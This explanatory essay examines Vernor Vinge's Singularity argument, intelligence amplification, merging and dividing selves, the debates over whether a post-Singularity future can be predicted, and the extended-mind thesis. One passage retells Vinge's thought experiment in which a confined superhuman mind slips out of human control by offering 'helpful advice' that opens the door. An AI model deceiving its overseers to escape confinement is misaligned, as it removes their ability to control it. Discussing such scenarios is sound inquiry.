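# Will Humans Remain Individuals or Merge into Collective Minds? Vinge's Singularity and Intelligence Amplification

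## What did Vinge say would happen to the self?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence appears and earlier ways of thinking about human affairs stop working. Most writing on the subject concerns artificial intelligence (AI), meaning machines that could think for themselves. A less familiar strand concerns intelligence amplification (IA), which means increasing people's mental abilities by connecting them to computers, networks or one another. A superhuman machine might displace or kill people, whereas amplification, carried far enough, might leave people in existence but make it hard to tell where one person ends and the next begins.

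Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and won Hugo Awards for his science fiction. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* describes a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In 1993 he drew on both fields to make the full argument in an essay for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. The *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version the same year, and a couple of the changes concern the self.

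### The Singularity and the ways to reach it

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, defined the Singularity as the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The creation of entities with greater than human intelligence would cause it. He expected this within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge reasoned that natural selection is slow because actual animals have to live out each solution, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running what-ifs in their heads. A greater mind would do this faster still, and could design an even greater mind. He concluded that people living before the singularity can say very little about what comes after it, though this conclusion is open to challenge. The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier spoken of an approaching "essential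 singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress. Vinge considered the superhuman mind essential to the singularity, and thought that without it there would only be more technical riches than anyone could absorb.

He named four ways in which such a mind might arrive. Researchers might build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as one superhuman entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. He called the work on networks and interfaces intelligence amplification. In the network case, people are already part of the entity that wakes up, so the question of whose mind it is arises from the start.

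### Amplification as the easier road

Vinge thought people overlooked intelligence amplification (IA) because it seemed mundane. He considered every improvement in finding or sharing information to be, in some sense, a gain over natural intelligence, though most of the engineers responsible did not see their work that way. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test that existed at the time.

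Vinge argued that intelligence amplification (IA) is easier than AI because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. Anyone building a mind from nothing must first find out what human minds are and then build machines that reproduce them in full, whereas amplification starts with a mind that works. He offered two precedents from biology, which he admitted were conjectural. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that mutualism, a partnership between different organisms, drives much of evolution.

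Most of the projects Vinge recommended would have suited an ordinary computer science department. They included chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers, tools for artists, and decision software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving it. He also wanted office networks that would let a team work as a "combination organism". Links into the brain came further down the list. He thought a connection carrying 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke patients, and that the surgeon might not need to choose the target neurons precisely, since people can learn to use a crude channel. A connection into the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but it would require knowledge of the fine-scale architecture of vision and an enormous web of electrodes. If the new channel had to work in addition to the eyes, the problem would become "vastly more intractable".

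These figures weaken the argument that IA is the easier route. A slow link can work without much understanding of the brain, but a link ten thousand times faster needs that understanding, which brings back much of the difficulty IA was supposed to avoid. Yet it was the fast links that Vinge expected to change what a self is.

He had also hoped to find that IA was safer, but reported that he could not. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that IA for individual humans "creates a rather sinister elite". In the magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge makes the claim himself without mentioning the reviewer. Part of the fear is inequality, since a few people would have far greater powers than the rest. The other part is that amplified humans would keep the millions of years of evolutionary baggage that makes people treat competition as deadly, even in a modern economy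 where losers can copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. A creature designed from scratch might be much more benign than one built on "fang and talon". The human starting point, which was supposed to make IA easy, therefore also makes it frightening. Vinge noted that the more egalitarian possibility, an Internet that wakes up along with all mankind, could also be seen as a nightmare.

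### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge's view of the self depends on a distinction he drew earlier, while discussing whether people could confine a superhuman machine. Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, had argued that they could, and could safely examine its results. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house, with only limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over several years, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. At that ratio, a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for the masters.

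He called this kind of advantage "weak superhumanity", meaning a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. "Strong superhumanity" would be something more, though he admitted that he could not say precisely what. He asked whether a thousand years of life would give a dog's mind, run at very high speed, any human insight. The implied answer is no, because more time would not supply what the dog lacks. In the symposium version he added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before running it fast. The difference between dog and human is therefore in how the mind is organised, and a strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours in the same way.

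The example makes the distinction clear but doesn't establish that any mind could exceed ours in kind, as ours exceeds a dog's. The distinction still matters in the essay, where Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence pictured only the weak form. A person running at high speed would still be one person, with one memory and one point of view, and would pose no new puzzle about where a self ends, but a mind organised differently might.

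### Ego, bandwidth and the frame of good and evil

Vinge began the essay's last section by supposing that people could have the Singularity they most wanted. Humans would become their own successors, anyone who preferred to stay unaltered would be treated kindly, and lives could last as long as the universe. He argued that even then the "philosophical problems themselves become intimidating".

Vinge began with immortality. He thought a mind whose capacity never increased could not live forever, because within some thousands of years it would be repeating itself like a "tape loop". It would have to grow to go on living, but a mind that had grown far enough might look back on its first self with little "fellow-feeling", even if it still contained everything in that earlier self along with vastly more. One objection is that a mind of fixed size could avoid the loop by forgetting, so that old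 experiences seemed new. That is probably right, but a mind that has forgotten its first thousand years has lost touch with its early self just as surely as one that has outgrown it.

The first problem would arise even for a single immortal living alone. The second comes from connection. Vinge expected the world after the Singularity to have networks with extremely high bandwidth (the amount of information a link carries per second). A central feature of strongly superhuman entities would be their ability to communicate at variable bandwidths, some far above those of speech or writing. He then asked what happens when "pieces of ego can be copied and merged", and when a self-awareness can grow or shrink to fit the problem it is working on. For example, five people might merge into one awareness to work on a hard problem and then divide again when they have finished, perhaps into four people,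 and perhaps with some of the memories going to different people than before. There would be no settled answer to how many people had worked on the problem.

He called these "essential features of strong superhumanity and the Singularity", so he did not think careful engineering might remove them. They would make the era strange even if it came about benignly. He raised the matter as a question, though, and did not explain what a piece of ego is or how anyone would copy one. His two versions also differ on how much is at stake. In the symposium text, IA undercuts "the importance of ego", which would leave people with selves that matter less than they used to. In the magazine text, it undercuts "our concept of ego", so the idea of a self may no longer describe what exists.

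Vinge wrote that from one angle, all this resembles our happiest dreams, a place where "we can truly know one another". From another, it resembles the worst case he had described earlier in the essay, in which minds of roughly human ability serve as components of larger ones. Some would do nothing but signal processing, while others would be quite human-like but with a one-sided dedication that would put them in a mental hospital in our time. In both the dream and the worst case, a mind becomes part of something bigger, and the difference is how one feels about it.

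Vinge declined to choose between them. He thought the new era would be too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes isolated, immutable minds with only tenuous, low-bandwidth links between them. He did not explain why good and evil depend on such minds, but one can supply reasons. Blame requires that the person who did the wrong still exists to answer for it. Theft and generosity require a distinction between what is mine and what is yours. Consent requires one party who can refuse another. If minds pool, divide, and change beyond recognition, these concepts become hard to apply.

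Vinge still believed that some notions of ethics would apply, and he saw "glimmerings" of them. One was a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he remembered from the statistician I. J. Good, which he paraphrased as treating your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. The other was the possibility of rules for telling self from others "on the basis of bandwidth of connection". He seems to have meant that the parts of one mind exchange a lot of information with each other and very little with other minds, so a self might be a region within which the links are fast. He gave this idea only a single clause, introduced by "perhaps", and whether bandwidth could mark the edge of a self is a hard question. He closed by reassuring readers that much of what we value need never be lost, and he listed knowledge, memory and thought, but not persons.

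### Earlier versions of the idea

Little of this was wholly new. The idea of runaway machine improvement came from Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He argued that such a machine would not be a tool for humans, just as humans are not tools for rabbits.

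The pioneers of IA were more cautious about the self than Vinge, who did not list the two best known, Licklider and Engelbart, among his sources. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), Licklider hoped that brains and computers would soon be coupled "very tightly" and think as no human brain had ever thought. His model was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, which cannot live without each other but remain two organisms. People would set the goals and judge the results, at least in the early years, while computers did the routine work. When Licklider recorded his own working hours in 1957, he found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He conceded that machines alone might dominate thinking in the distant future and treated the partnership as an interim of perhaps fifteen years, though possibly ten or 500. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*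 (1962), Engelbart looked for ways that technology could give "direct aid to an individual" in understanding and solving complex problems, and he did not question whether that person would remain an individual.

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the physicist J. D. Bernal described minds that actually join. He reasoned that once surgeons could connect a nerve to an electrical device, they could connect it to a brain cell in another person. The links would at first carry thoughts between people who were working together, then become more or less permanent over time, until several brains functioned as one "dual or multiple organism". Such a compound mind could be immortal, as new members replaced dying ones whose memories had already passed into the common stock. Yet Bernal held that each member would keep a certain individuality, because the network of cells inside a single brain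 would stay denser than the network between brains. His argument is similar to Vinge's remark about bandwidth more than sixty years later, except that Vinge supposed the connection between brains could vary, while Bernal took for granted that it would stay sparser. If it can vary, Bernal's argument no longer guarantees that members keep their individuality.

The novelist Olaf Stapledon imagined several kinds of group mind. In *The Last Men*, a chapter of his *Last and First Men*, the final human species lives in groups of ninety-six. Each member is a distinct individual in daily life, with private tastes and foibles, but the group often wakes as a single mind that perceives the world from all its bodies at once. When that state ends, the members remember only as much of it as an individual mind can hold. In *Star Maker*, Stapledon (1937) described flocks of sparrow-sized creatures joined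 by radio. Within about a cubic mile, the flock is one intelligent person. A creature that strays outside loses contact and becomes a simple animal bent on getting back. Only the human group has members who are people in their own right. Vinge cited *Star Maker*, but only as an example of how far in the future writers could once place such fantasies.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

Phrases like "group mind" cover largely unrelated cases, and Vinge's essay moves freely among them. Danaher and Petersen (2020) offer a useful way to sort these cases in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, which argues for taking such societies seriously as a possible good. They use "hivemind" broadly for any case in which individuals together form a further agent of some moral significance, and narrowly for one in which the individuals have dissolved and can't be recovered as separate entities. They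 doubt there is a sharp line between the two.

Danaher and Petersen argue that people can be unified to different degrees in two respects. Rational unity is the degree to which several people share beliefs, desires, intentions and deliberation, so that they form one rational agent. Phenomenal unity (their word is "phenomenological") is the degree to which they share the same experience, so that in some sense they see, hear or feel the same thing. Both depend on how much the people share and how long the sharing lasts. People can also have one kind of unity without the other. Danaher and Petersen imagine a grandmother who watches through a parent's eyes as a baby takes its first steps. She would share the parent's experience, but the two could still disagree about everything to do with raising the child.

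Four cases can be placed on these axes:

| Case | Rational unity between people | Phenomenal unity between people | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with tools | None; only one person is involved | None | A doctor checking a dose on a phone |
| Collectively intelligent group | Usually low and brief | None | Strangers on a help forum fixing a computer fault |
| Group agent | Moderate to high | None, or very little | A company, or a couple running a household |
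| Merged mind | High | High | No pair of people; the nearest case is the two halves of one brain |

A person with tools may be very clever, but there is no one else for them to merge with. Even if the phone counts as part of the doctor's mind, there is still only one mind.

The help forum is an example of collective intelligence, the ability of a group to solve problems whether or not the group has a mind. Vinge gave a similar example, USENET, an early network of discussion boards where administrators helped one another. He thought the computer systems of 1993 would have failed because of their complexity without this "group mind". The contributors needed to share little besides an interest in the fault they were discussing.

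A company is different because it holds positions and acts on them. It can continue to intend to open a factory while individual directors disagree. Danaher and Petersen count couples, teams, companies and states as group agents of a sort, though they think large states often contain too much discord for the description to be credible. A group can have occasional conflict and still be an agent, just as a single person can have conflicting desires. A group agent isn't necessarily intelligent, since many committees reach firm collective decisions that are worse than any member would have made alone.

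No two people today form a merged mind. For comparison, Danaher and Petersen cite the philosopher Paul Churchland. He suggested that the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres between the brain's hemispheres, already works as a high-bandwidth channel between two otherwise independent systems. He thought hemispheres in different people could, in principle, learn to communicate in a similar way.

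These axes describe the result of joining people together, but not how they are connected. *Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) classifies the connections separately, by how directly a technology acts on the brain, rather than through speech or writing, and by how far information flows in all directions among the participants. Most tools in daily use score low on both measures, so the paper suggests that we may live in an era of connected minds and not yet of collective ones. It also divides direct brain links into weak ones, where separate people collaborate, and strong ones, which create a new joint entity. Weak and strong links can score the same on both measures, so knowing how people are connected is not enough to tell whether a new entity has appeared.

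Vinge's chess teams are people with tools, and his office networks and Internet are groups, whatever he meant by "combination organism". He reaches merged minds only in the last section, by assuming that the links will get faster. But bandwidth is a property of the connection, and he gives no argument that a faster link would turn a good team into a single mind.

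## Is life after superhuman intelligence impossible to foresee?

Vinge argued that people living before the Singularity can say very little about what comes after it, yet he ended the same essay by forecasting selves that merge and divide. If he was right about the limits of prediction, nobody can know whether amplified humans would merge, and his forecast is only a guess.

### The argument

Vinge first ran into the problem while writing fiction. The hero of his early story "Bookworm, Run!" is a chimpanzee raised to human intelligence. He never wrote the important sequel, which would have been about the first amplified human. When he tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The entry *Vingean uncertainty* on Arbital, a reference site about making AI safe, opens with this anecdote.

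By 1993 Vinge thought that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to tell specific stories about what technology may do, had the same trouble. They felt "an opaque wall across the future". Galactic empires had once seemed to belong to posthuman beings, and now even interplanetary ones did. He also compared the coming change to the rise of humans among the animals. In his talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) made the comparison more starkly, saying that what follows the Singularity is as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm".

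Written out as steps, the argument runs:

1. Minds smarter than ours will shape the future after the Singularity.
2. We cannot model a mind smarter than our own.
3. We can model a future only by modelling the minds that shape it.
4. So we cannot model the future after the Singularity.

Vinge stated the first two steps more or less openly, but he never defended the third, which the conclusion requires. The third step looks false as it stands, because a demographer can forecast the size of a city without modelling the mind of anyone in it.

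The trouble writers had is evidence only for a demanding version of step 2. A novelist has to supply a character's exact words and plans, which a forecaster can often do without.

### Popper's older argument

The philosopher Karl Popper had reached a similar conclusion decades earlier, with an argument that didn't depend on superhuman minds. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued against the belief that history follows laws towards a fixed end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that no scientific predictor, "human or otherwise", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. No society can therefore predict what it will know later, so nobody can predict the course of history.

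Popper traces the difficulty of foreseeing the future to what people will know, while Vinge traces it to the kind of minds that will know it. If Popper was right, there has always been a limit to how far ahead people can see, and a society of superhuman minds would face a limit of its own. The Singularity would then bring the existing limit closer, because discoveries would come faster.

Popper's views also apply to Vinge's dates. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, but human society is neither isolated nor repetitive. Popper also distinguished laws from trends, which can reverse when the conditions behind them change. Vinge got his window of 2005 to 2030 by extending a trend in computer hardware. He seems to have understood the risk, since he listed signs that would show the trend was failing.

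Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* reports a well-known reply to Popper. Some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build a set, so it may be possible to have a general idea of future knowledge without the details. The article instead argues that Popper wins by definition. If "future knowledge" means what nobody knows yet, then of course nobody knows it yet, but that doesn't prove there will be any. This objection is correct but barely weakens Popper's argument, since hardly anyone doubts that there will be discoveries. The television example is a stronger objection because it shows that people can foresee what an invention will do without knowing how to make it. Vinge's forecast of very fast links between minds is a prediction of that kind.

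### The 1998 exchange

The economist Robin Hanson organised the most sustained criticism of Vinge's idea. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) explains that he invited 34 people to comment because conversations about it tended to wander. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. For two weeks that September, they and anyone else who wished to join debated the idea on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped technology would take humanity beyond its present limits.

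Some commentators doubted step 1. The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that superintelligent machines might want a niche that people hardly use. Humans and bacteria both have a fair claim to dominate the Earth, depending on what one means by "dominate". The philosopher Max More thought that even a very clever machine would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and firms, and he expected a "Surge" in progress. If More was right, ordinary institutions, which we know a fair amount about, would go on shaping events for some time after the first superhuman mind appeared.

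Hanson's own objection, in a post to the list titled *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims* (Hanson 1998), was about timing. He accepted that our descendants in a billion years may be very hard to imagine, but questioned Vinge's radical claim that they would be that hard to imagine within a few years. Hanson thought this claim assumed that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster. He countered that progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the twentieth century without much effect on economic growth.

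Step 2 drew the most criticism. Vinge had said elsewhere that we would understand superhumans about as well as a goldfish understands us. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they lack abstract thought, whereas a creature with general language can learn a good deal about minds superior to its own. Hal Finney, writing on the list, was more willing to accept the comparison with lower creatures. A butterfly is born with a model of the world in which large animals are to be avoided, and in those terms it predicts humans quite well. The model helps it avoid a collector's net but gives it no understanding of pesticides.

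The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three claims that people had combined under one word: that progress would become almost vertical, that superintelligence would arrive, and that what followed would be unpredictable. He rejected the third. Anyone who believed that nothing could be known about the later world would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well. He offered some predictions, such as a wave of colonisation moving through space at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also argued that a superintelligence would keep the values its makers gave it, unless they made a serious mistake. Its makers will probably hold one of only a few sets of values, so the future may have only a few "tracks". This argument depends heavily on the makers avoiding such a mistake, and Bostrom admitted that even someone who knew the values might be unable to work out what they would lead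 to, or to imagine living in that world.

Bostrom's practical point also applies to Vinge. In his 1993 essay, Vinge tells readers that they are free to set "initial conditions" for the Singularity, and nobody can choose between initial conditions without some idea of where each one leads.

Vinge conceded that he had no decisive argument against Hanson. He still had an intuition that superhumans would be unknowable, but he had come to find a milder picture more plausible, in which the part of the creature that makes decisions might not be much deeper than a human. That part would sit on top of an internal society of lesser processes far more complicated than ours. Vinge now claimed only that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. Hanson had little objection to that, but later complained that the concept had shrunk to the idea that big changes will come once there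 are superhumans.

### Knowing who will win

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had also commented in 1998, returned to the problem in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One school, Accelerating Change, holds that technology feeds on itself and follows smooth curves, so people can predict when future inventions will arrive. The Intelligence Explosion school expects the runaway growth in intelligence that Good described. Yudkowsky put Vinge in the Event Horizon school, which makes the modest claim that minds better than ours will make the future different in kind. A stronger version holds that the future is "absolutely unpredictable", because one must be at least as smart as such a mind to know what it would do.

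Yudkowsky thought the modest claims of the Singularity schools support one another while the strong claims conflict. For example, anyone who extends today's hardware curve to 2099 is predicting what superhuman minds will do, which conflicts with the claim that their actions can't be foreseen. Vinge drew on all of the schools but avoided part of this conflict by following the curve only as far as the Singularity. He still expected runaway progress after that point, which is itself a forecast about life after the Singularity.

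According to Arbital, the strong claim is half right. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers were weaker players than the program, so they couldn't predict every move. They could still predict that it would try to win, and usually would. Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for this state of mind, in which we become less sure of a player's moves and more sure of the result as the player gets stronger.

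In chess's Elo rating system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. A 400-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.91, and an 800-point lead gives about 0.99. Over a hundred games, the player with a 400-point lead would be expected to score about 91 points, which could come from 91 wins and nine losses, or from 82 wins and 18 draws. The formula doesn't include the position on the board, so it gives no information about the next move.

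Predicting moves requires a different tool, such as the chess model described in *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017), which assigns a probability to every possible move at every turn. It starts from the values that strong chess programs give to those moves and adds a few parameters for the player's skill. The model can forecast a human's play, at least in probabilities, because the programs play better than the human. No better player exists to supply those values when the model is applied to the best player in existence, so step 2 holds in that narrow form.

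A thought experiment on Arbital is meant to show that a belief about who will win a chess game need not come from beliefs about individual moves. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, its opponent writes down a probability for every legal option. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves by drawing from those probabilities, so the opponent has the same expectations about each program's next move. But if Deep Blue makes a move that looked unlikely, the opponent should suspect that the move is stronger than it appeared and become less confident of winning. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it is probably just a poor move drawn by chance. The opponent knows that Deep Blue chooses moves because they lead to a win, and probabilities for single moves don't include that knowledge.

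One reader of a companion entry, Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, objected that a person could in theory work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict its moves exactly. That is true, so Deep Blue's advantage is largely speed, which Vinge would have called weak superhumanity. In 1998, Damien Sullivan made a similar claim about all possible minds, arguing that humans can act as general-purpose computers and could therefore follow anything, given enough time and memory. But a person could carry out every step of a computation correctly without understanding the computation as a whole.

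### What chess has that the future may lack

The chess example works because the rules stay the same and everyone knows what the players want. Elo ratings also depend on a record of past games and on each player remaining one player.

We have little of this for the Singularity. If Bostrom was right, we might know a superhuman mind's goals from those of its makers, but only if the makers succeed in passing them on. Arbital suggests that we may be surer of such a mind's methods than of its goals. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. Nielsen argued that physics sets some rules that no intelligence can break, such as the ban on signals faster than light, but a clever enough player can change the rules of economies and governments. There is also no record of past games. And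 if selves can merge and divide, as Vinge expected, there may be no fixed list of players to rate.

Mathematics in 2026 is an intermediate case. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) discusses an example, found with an AI model, which shows that a long-standing conjecture in algebra is false in three or more dimensions. Tao noted that brute force would have been very unlikely to find the example, but that checking it is extremely quick. Mathematicians could not have predicted it, but they could follow it afterwards, unlike a flatworm at the opera. However, people who can check a result do not always understand it. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (STOC 2027 program committee, 2026) warns that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Like chess, mathematics also has a clear goal and fixed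 rules, so it is a poor guide to politics or family life after the Singularity.

### How Vinge could forecast merged egos

Vinge's remarks on high-bandwidth networking and merged egos are credible only if somebody can know something about the world after the Singularity. He must therefore either discount those remarks or accept that the future is partly foreseeable. Which he should do depends on what "unforeseeable" means, and his writings support at least three readings of it.

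On a strong reading, which the flatworm comparison illustrates, we can know nothing useful in advance and could not make sense of the later world even if we saw it. On a moderate reading, we cannot foresee the particular choices, institutions or experiences of superhuman minds, but we can know some limits on what they could do, some abilities they would probably have, and some things that would follow if certain conditions held. On a weak reading, forecasts will only be less reliable than usual, which is surely true, but people could have said the same before the printing press.

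The moderate reading fits the evidence best, and it is the only one that makes Vinge's essay consistent. In a July 1998 email, *Re: The Singularity*, Hanson wrote of a "vast region of predictability" between a wind-up toy and the incomprehensible, and many forecasts fall within it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, for example, predicts that AI will probably automate software improvement first and chip production last. Training a new AI model takes less time than building a new factory, and we can know that without knowing what any superhuman mind will think.

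Vinge's forecast is easiest to assess where it concerns abilities. If minds run on hardware that people can connect and copy, they will probably be able to exchange information much faster than speech allows. It is harder to predict whether they would use that ability to merge, because that depends on their choices or on the competition between them, and harder still to predict what merging would feel like.

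Vinge later separated two claims that the strong reading combines. In *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, Vinge (2012) observed that calling superhuman intelligence unpredictable is a weak claim, since people can say that about the future anyway. His bolder claim was that it would be unintelligible, even to someone whose friend had somehow gone ahead and reported back. He recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec had given him an answer to this in 1982. Moravec said that he intended to improve his own mind in step with the hardware, and that a person who did so would find the change smooth and understand it throughout.

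Moravec's answer matters more for amplification than for AI, because with amplification a person can ride the curve of rising intelligence. But it doesn't make the future easier to foresee from the start of the curve, or for anyone who stays behind. It also assumes that the person who arrives is the same one who set out, which merging puts in doubt.

### The record so far

Vinge's thirty-year forecast period ended in 2023, but his wider range extends to 2030. In the 2007 talk, he described the Singularity as creating, or becoming, creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". By that standard, it hasn't happened as of December 2026.

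Superhuman intelligence no longer looks remote. The evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models can complete some tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding about half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. Yet Epoch AI found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its own employees on any task drawn from its work. Machines have passed people in some abilities while lagging in others, which fits Hanson's view that intelligence has many dimensions better than it fits the idea of a ladder with flatworms at the bottom.

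Vinge's predicted symptoms of the Singularity have a mixed record. He thought the idea of the Singularity would spread until it became commonplace, and that prediction has held up well. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026), Andy Burnham warned that AI may soon improve itself without human direction. Vinge also expected automation to move into higher and higher-level jobs, which has begun, and to end in "true technological unemployment", for which there is less evidence. Only a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026).

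Vinge expected the event to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers involved. At the Accelerating Change conference, he distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years and has a start and end that people may dispute, from a hard takeoff, which might take under 100 hours (Vinge, 2005). Events so far look more like a soft takeoff. METR puts the doubling time of its measure at about 3.6 months, which is very fast but slow enough to plot on a graph. But this is weak evidence against a hard takeoff, since Vinge thought one would come without obvious precursors.

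He also thought a good deal about how he might be wrong. Vinge (2005) told an audience at USENIX, a computing conference, that no set of scenarios covers every surprise, but that scenarios help people know which symptoms to watch for. The failure he took most seriously was in software. At Accelerating Change he suggested that software's effectiveness might rise only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same amount of effectiveness, so exponential progress in chips would yield only linear progress in what computers can do. In the 2007 talk he imagined this leading to an "Age of Failed Dreams". Ever larger software projects would collapse, demand for better chips would disappear, and in 2040 elderly enthusiasts would be asking where the Singularity was.

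One symptom Vinge listed was that people would keep making software by ordinary software engineering. In 1998 he named the opposite sign: if the most powerful systems came from unpredictable, biological methods, the Singularity was probably on its way. Today's leading AI systems are close to what he had in mind, since they are neural networks that acquire their abilities in training rather than from rules written by programmers. Demand for chips hasn't dried up either. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. METR's measure has also grown exponentially, whereas under the logarithmic rule it would have grown linearly. This is not a strict test, because Vinge never said how to measure effectiveness,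 but the failure he described has not happened.

Progress in AI cannot rule out another kind of failure Vinge had in mind, in which a catastrophe prevents the Singularity. He always called the Singularity the most likely *non-catastrophic* outcome. In the 2007 talk he sketched three futures without it: a return to the nuclear standoff, a long golden age, and a "Wheel of Time" in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. He found the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the golden age.

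## Does AI amplify a person's mind or replace it?

Most of the projects Vinge recommended for intelligence amplification (IA) began with people working alongside ordinary computers. A person with a machine can usually do more than the person alone, but may not have become more intelligent. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, give the example of a calculator, which produces the right answer to a long multiplication without improving anyone's arithmetic. They reserve "enhancement" for technology that changes how a person functions. The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2023) likewise distinguishes AI that extends people's minds from AI that only enables them to behave in "artificially intelligent ways".

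Whether AI amplifies a person's mind or replaces it matters for Vinge's forecast. If an AI can become part of a person's mind, then a self can extend beyond the brain before anyone connects two brains. But if the AI does the person's thinking for them, the person isn't merging with anything and may eventually be unnecessary.

### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that thinking can take place partly outside the head. One of its examples is the game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Imagining a shape turned through ninety degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while choosing and using the rotation button takes about 300. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, and Clark and Chalmers count this as part of the players' thinking. Their rule, known as the parity principle, is that a process outside the head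 is part of a person's thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers extended the rule to beliefs with a story about two people. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as her memory guides hers.

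Only some of what a person can look up counts as a belief. Clark and Chalmers list four features of Otto's case. When the notebook is relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it, he can easily get the information, he automatically endorses what he finds, and the information is there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. They were unsure whether past endorsement is necessary, since people may pick up some beliefs without noticing.

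The list doesn't include the speed of the connection. Inga's memory probably has a much faster link to the rest of her mind than Otto's notebook has to his. But Clark and Chalmers imagined a third person, Lucy, whose biological memory had only a poor link to the rest of her brain, and who still plainly believed what she remembered. This counts against Vinge's suggestion that bandwidth might separate one self from another, at least where beliefs are concerned. They also thought that another person could fill the notebook's role, as when one partner in a very interdependent couple remembers things for both. They allowed that experiences may depend on the brain alone, so the couple would not need to share experiences.

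### Does a chatbot meet the conditions?

In 1998 Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet to fail several of these conditions for most people, though they thought certain files on a person's own computer might meet them. Someone who now consults a chatbot about everything, all day, meets the conditions of constant use and easy access about as well as Otto did. But Clark told New Scientist that people who extend their minds into online services are vulnerable to power cuts and cyberattacks. Oliveira (2025) proposes maintainability as a further condition in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*.

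Trust is a harder condition to meet. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that Otto doesn't check his notebook, whereas a sensible user checks a language model because it can be confidently wrong. They conclude that a person who uses the model well is consulting it, not making it part of their mind. This seems too strict. People double-check their own memories when a lot depends on them, and someone might reasonably trust a model without question on spelling but not on medicine.

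Automatic trust also makes a person easy to mislead. New Scientist describes a 2019 experiment at the University of Waterloo in which volunteers typed a list of words to help them remember it. When the researchers secretly added a word, the volunteers were highly confident it had been on the list all along. Clark and Chalmers had asked, but not answered, whether Otto would believe an entry someone else had put in his notebook.

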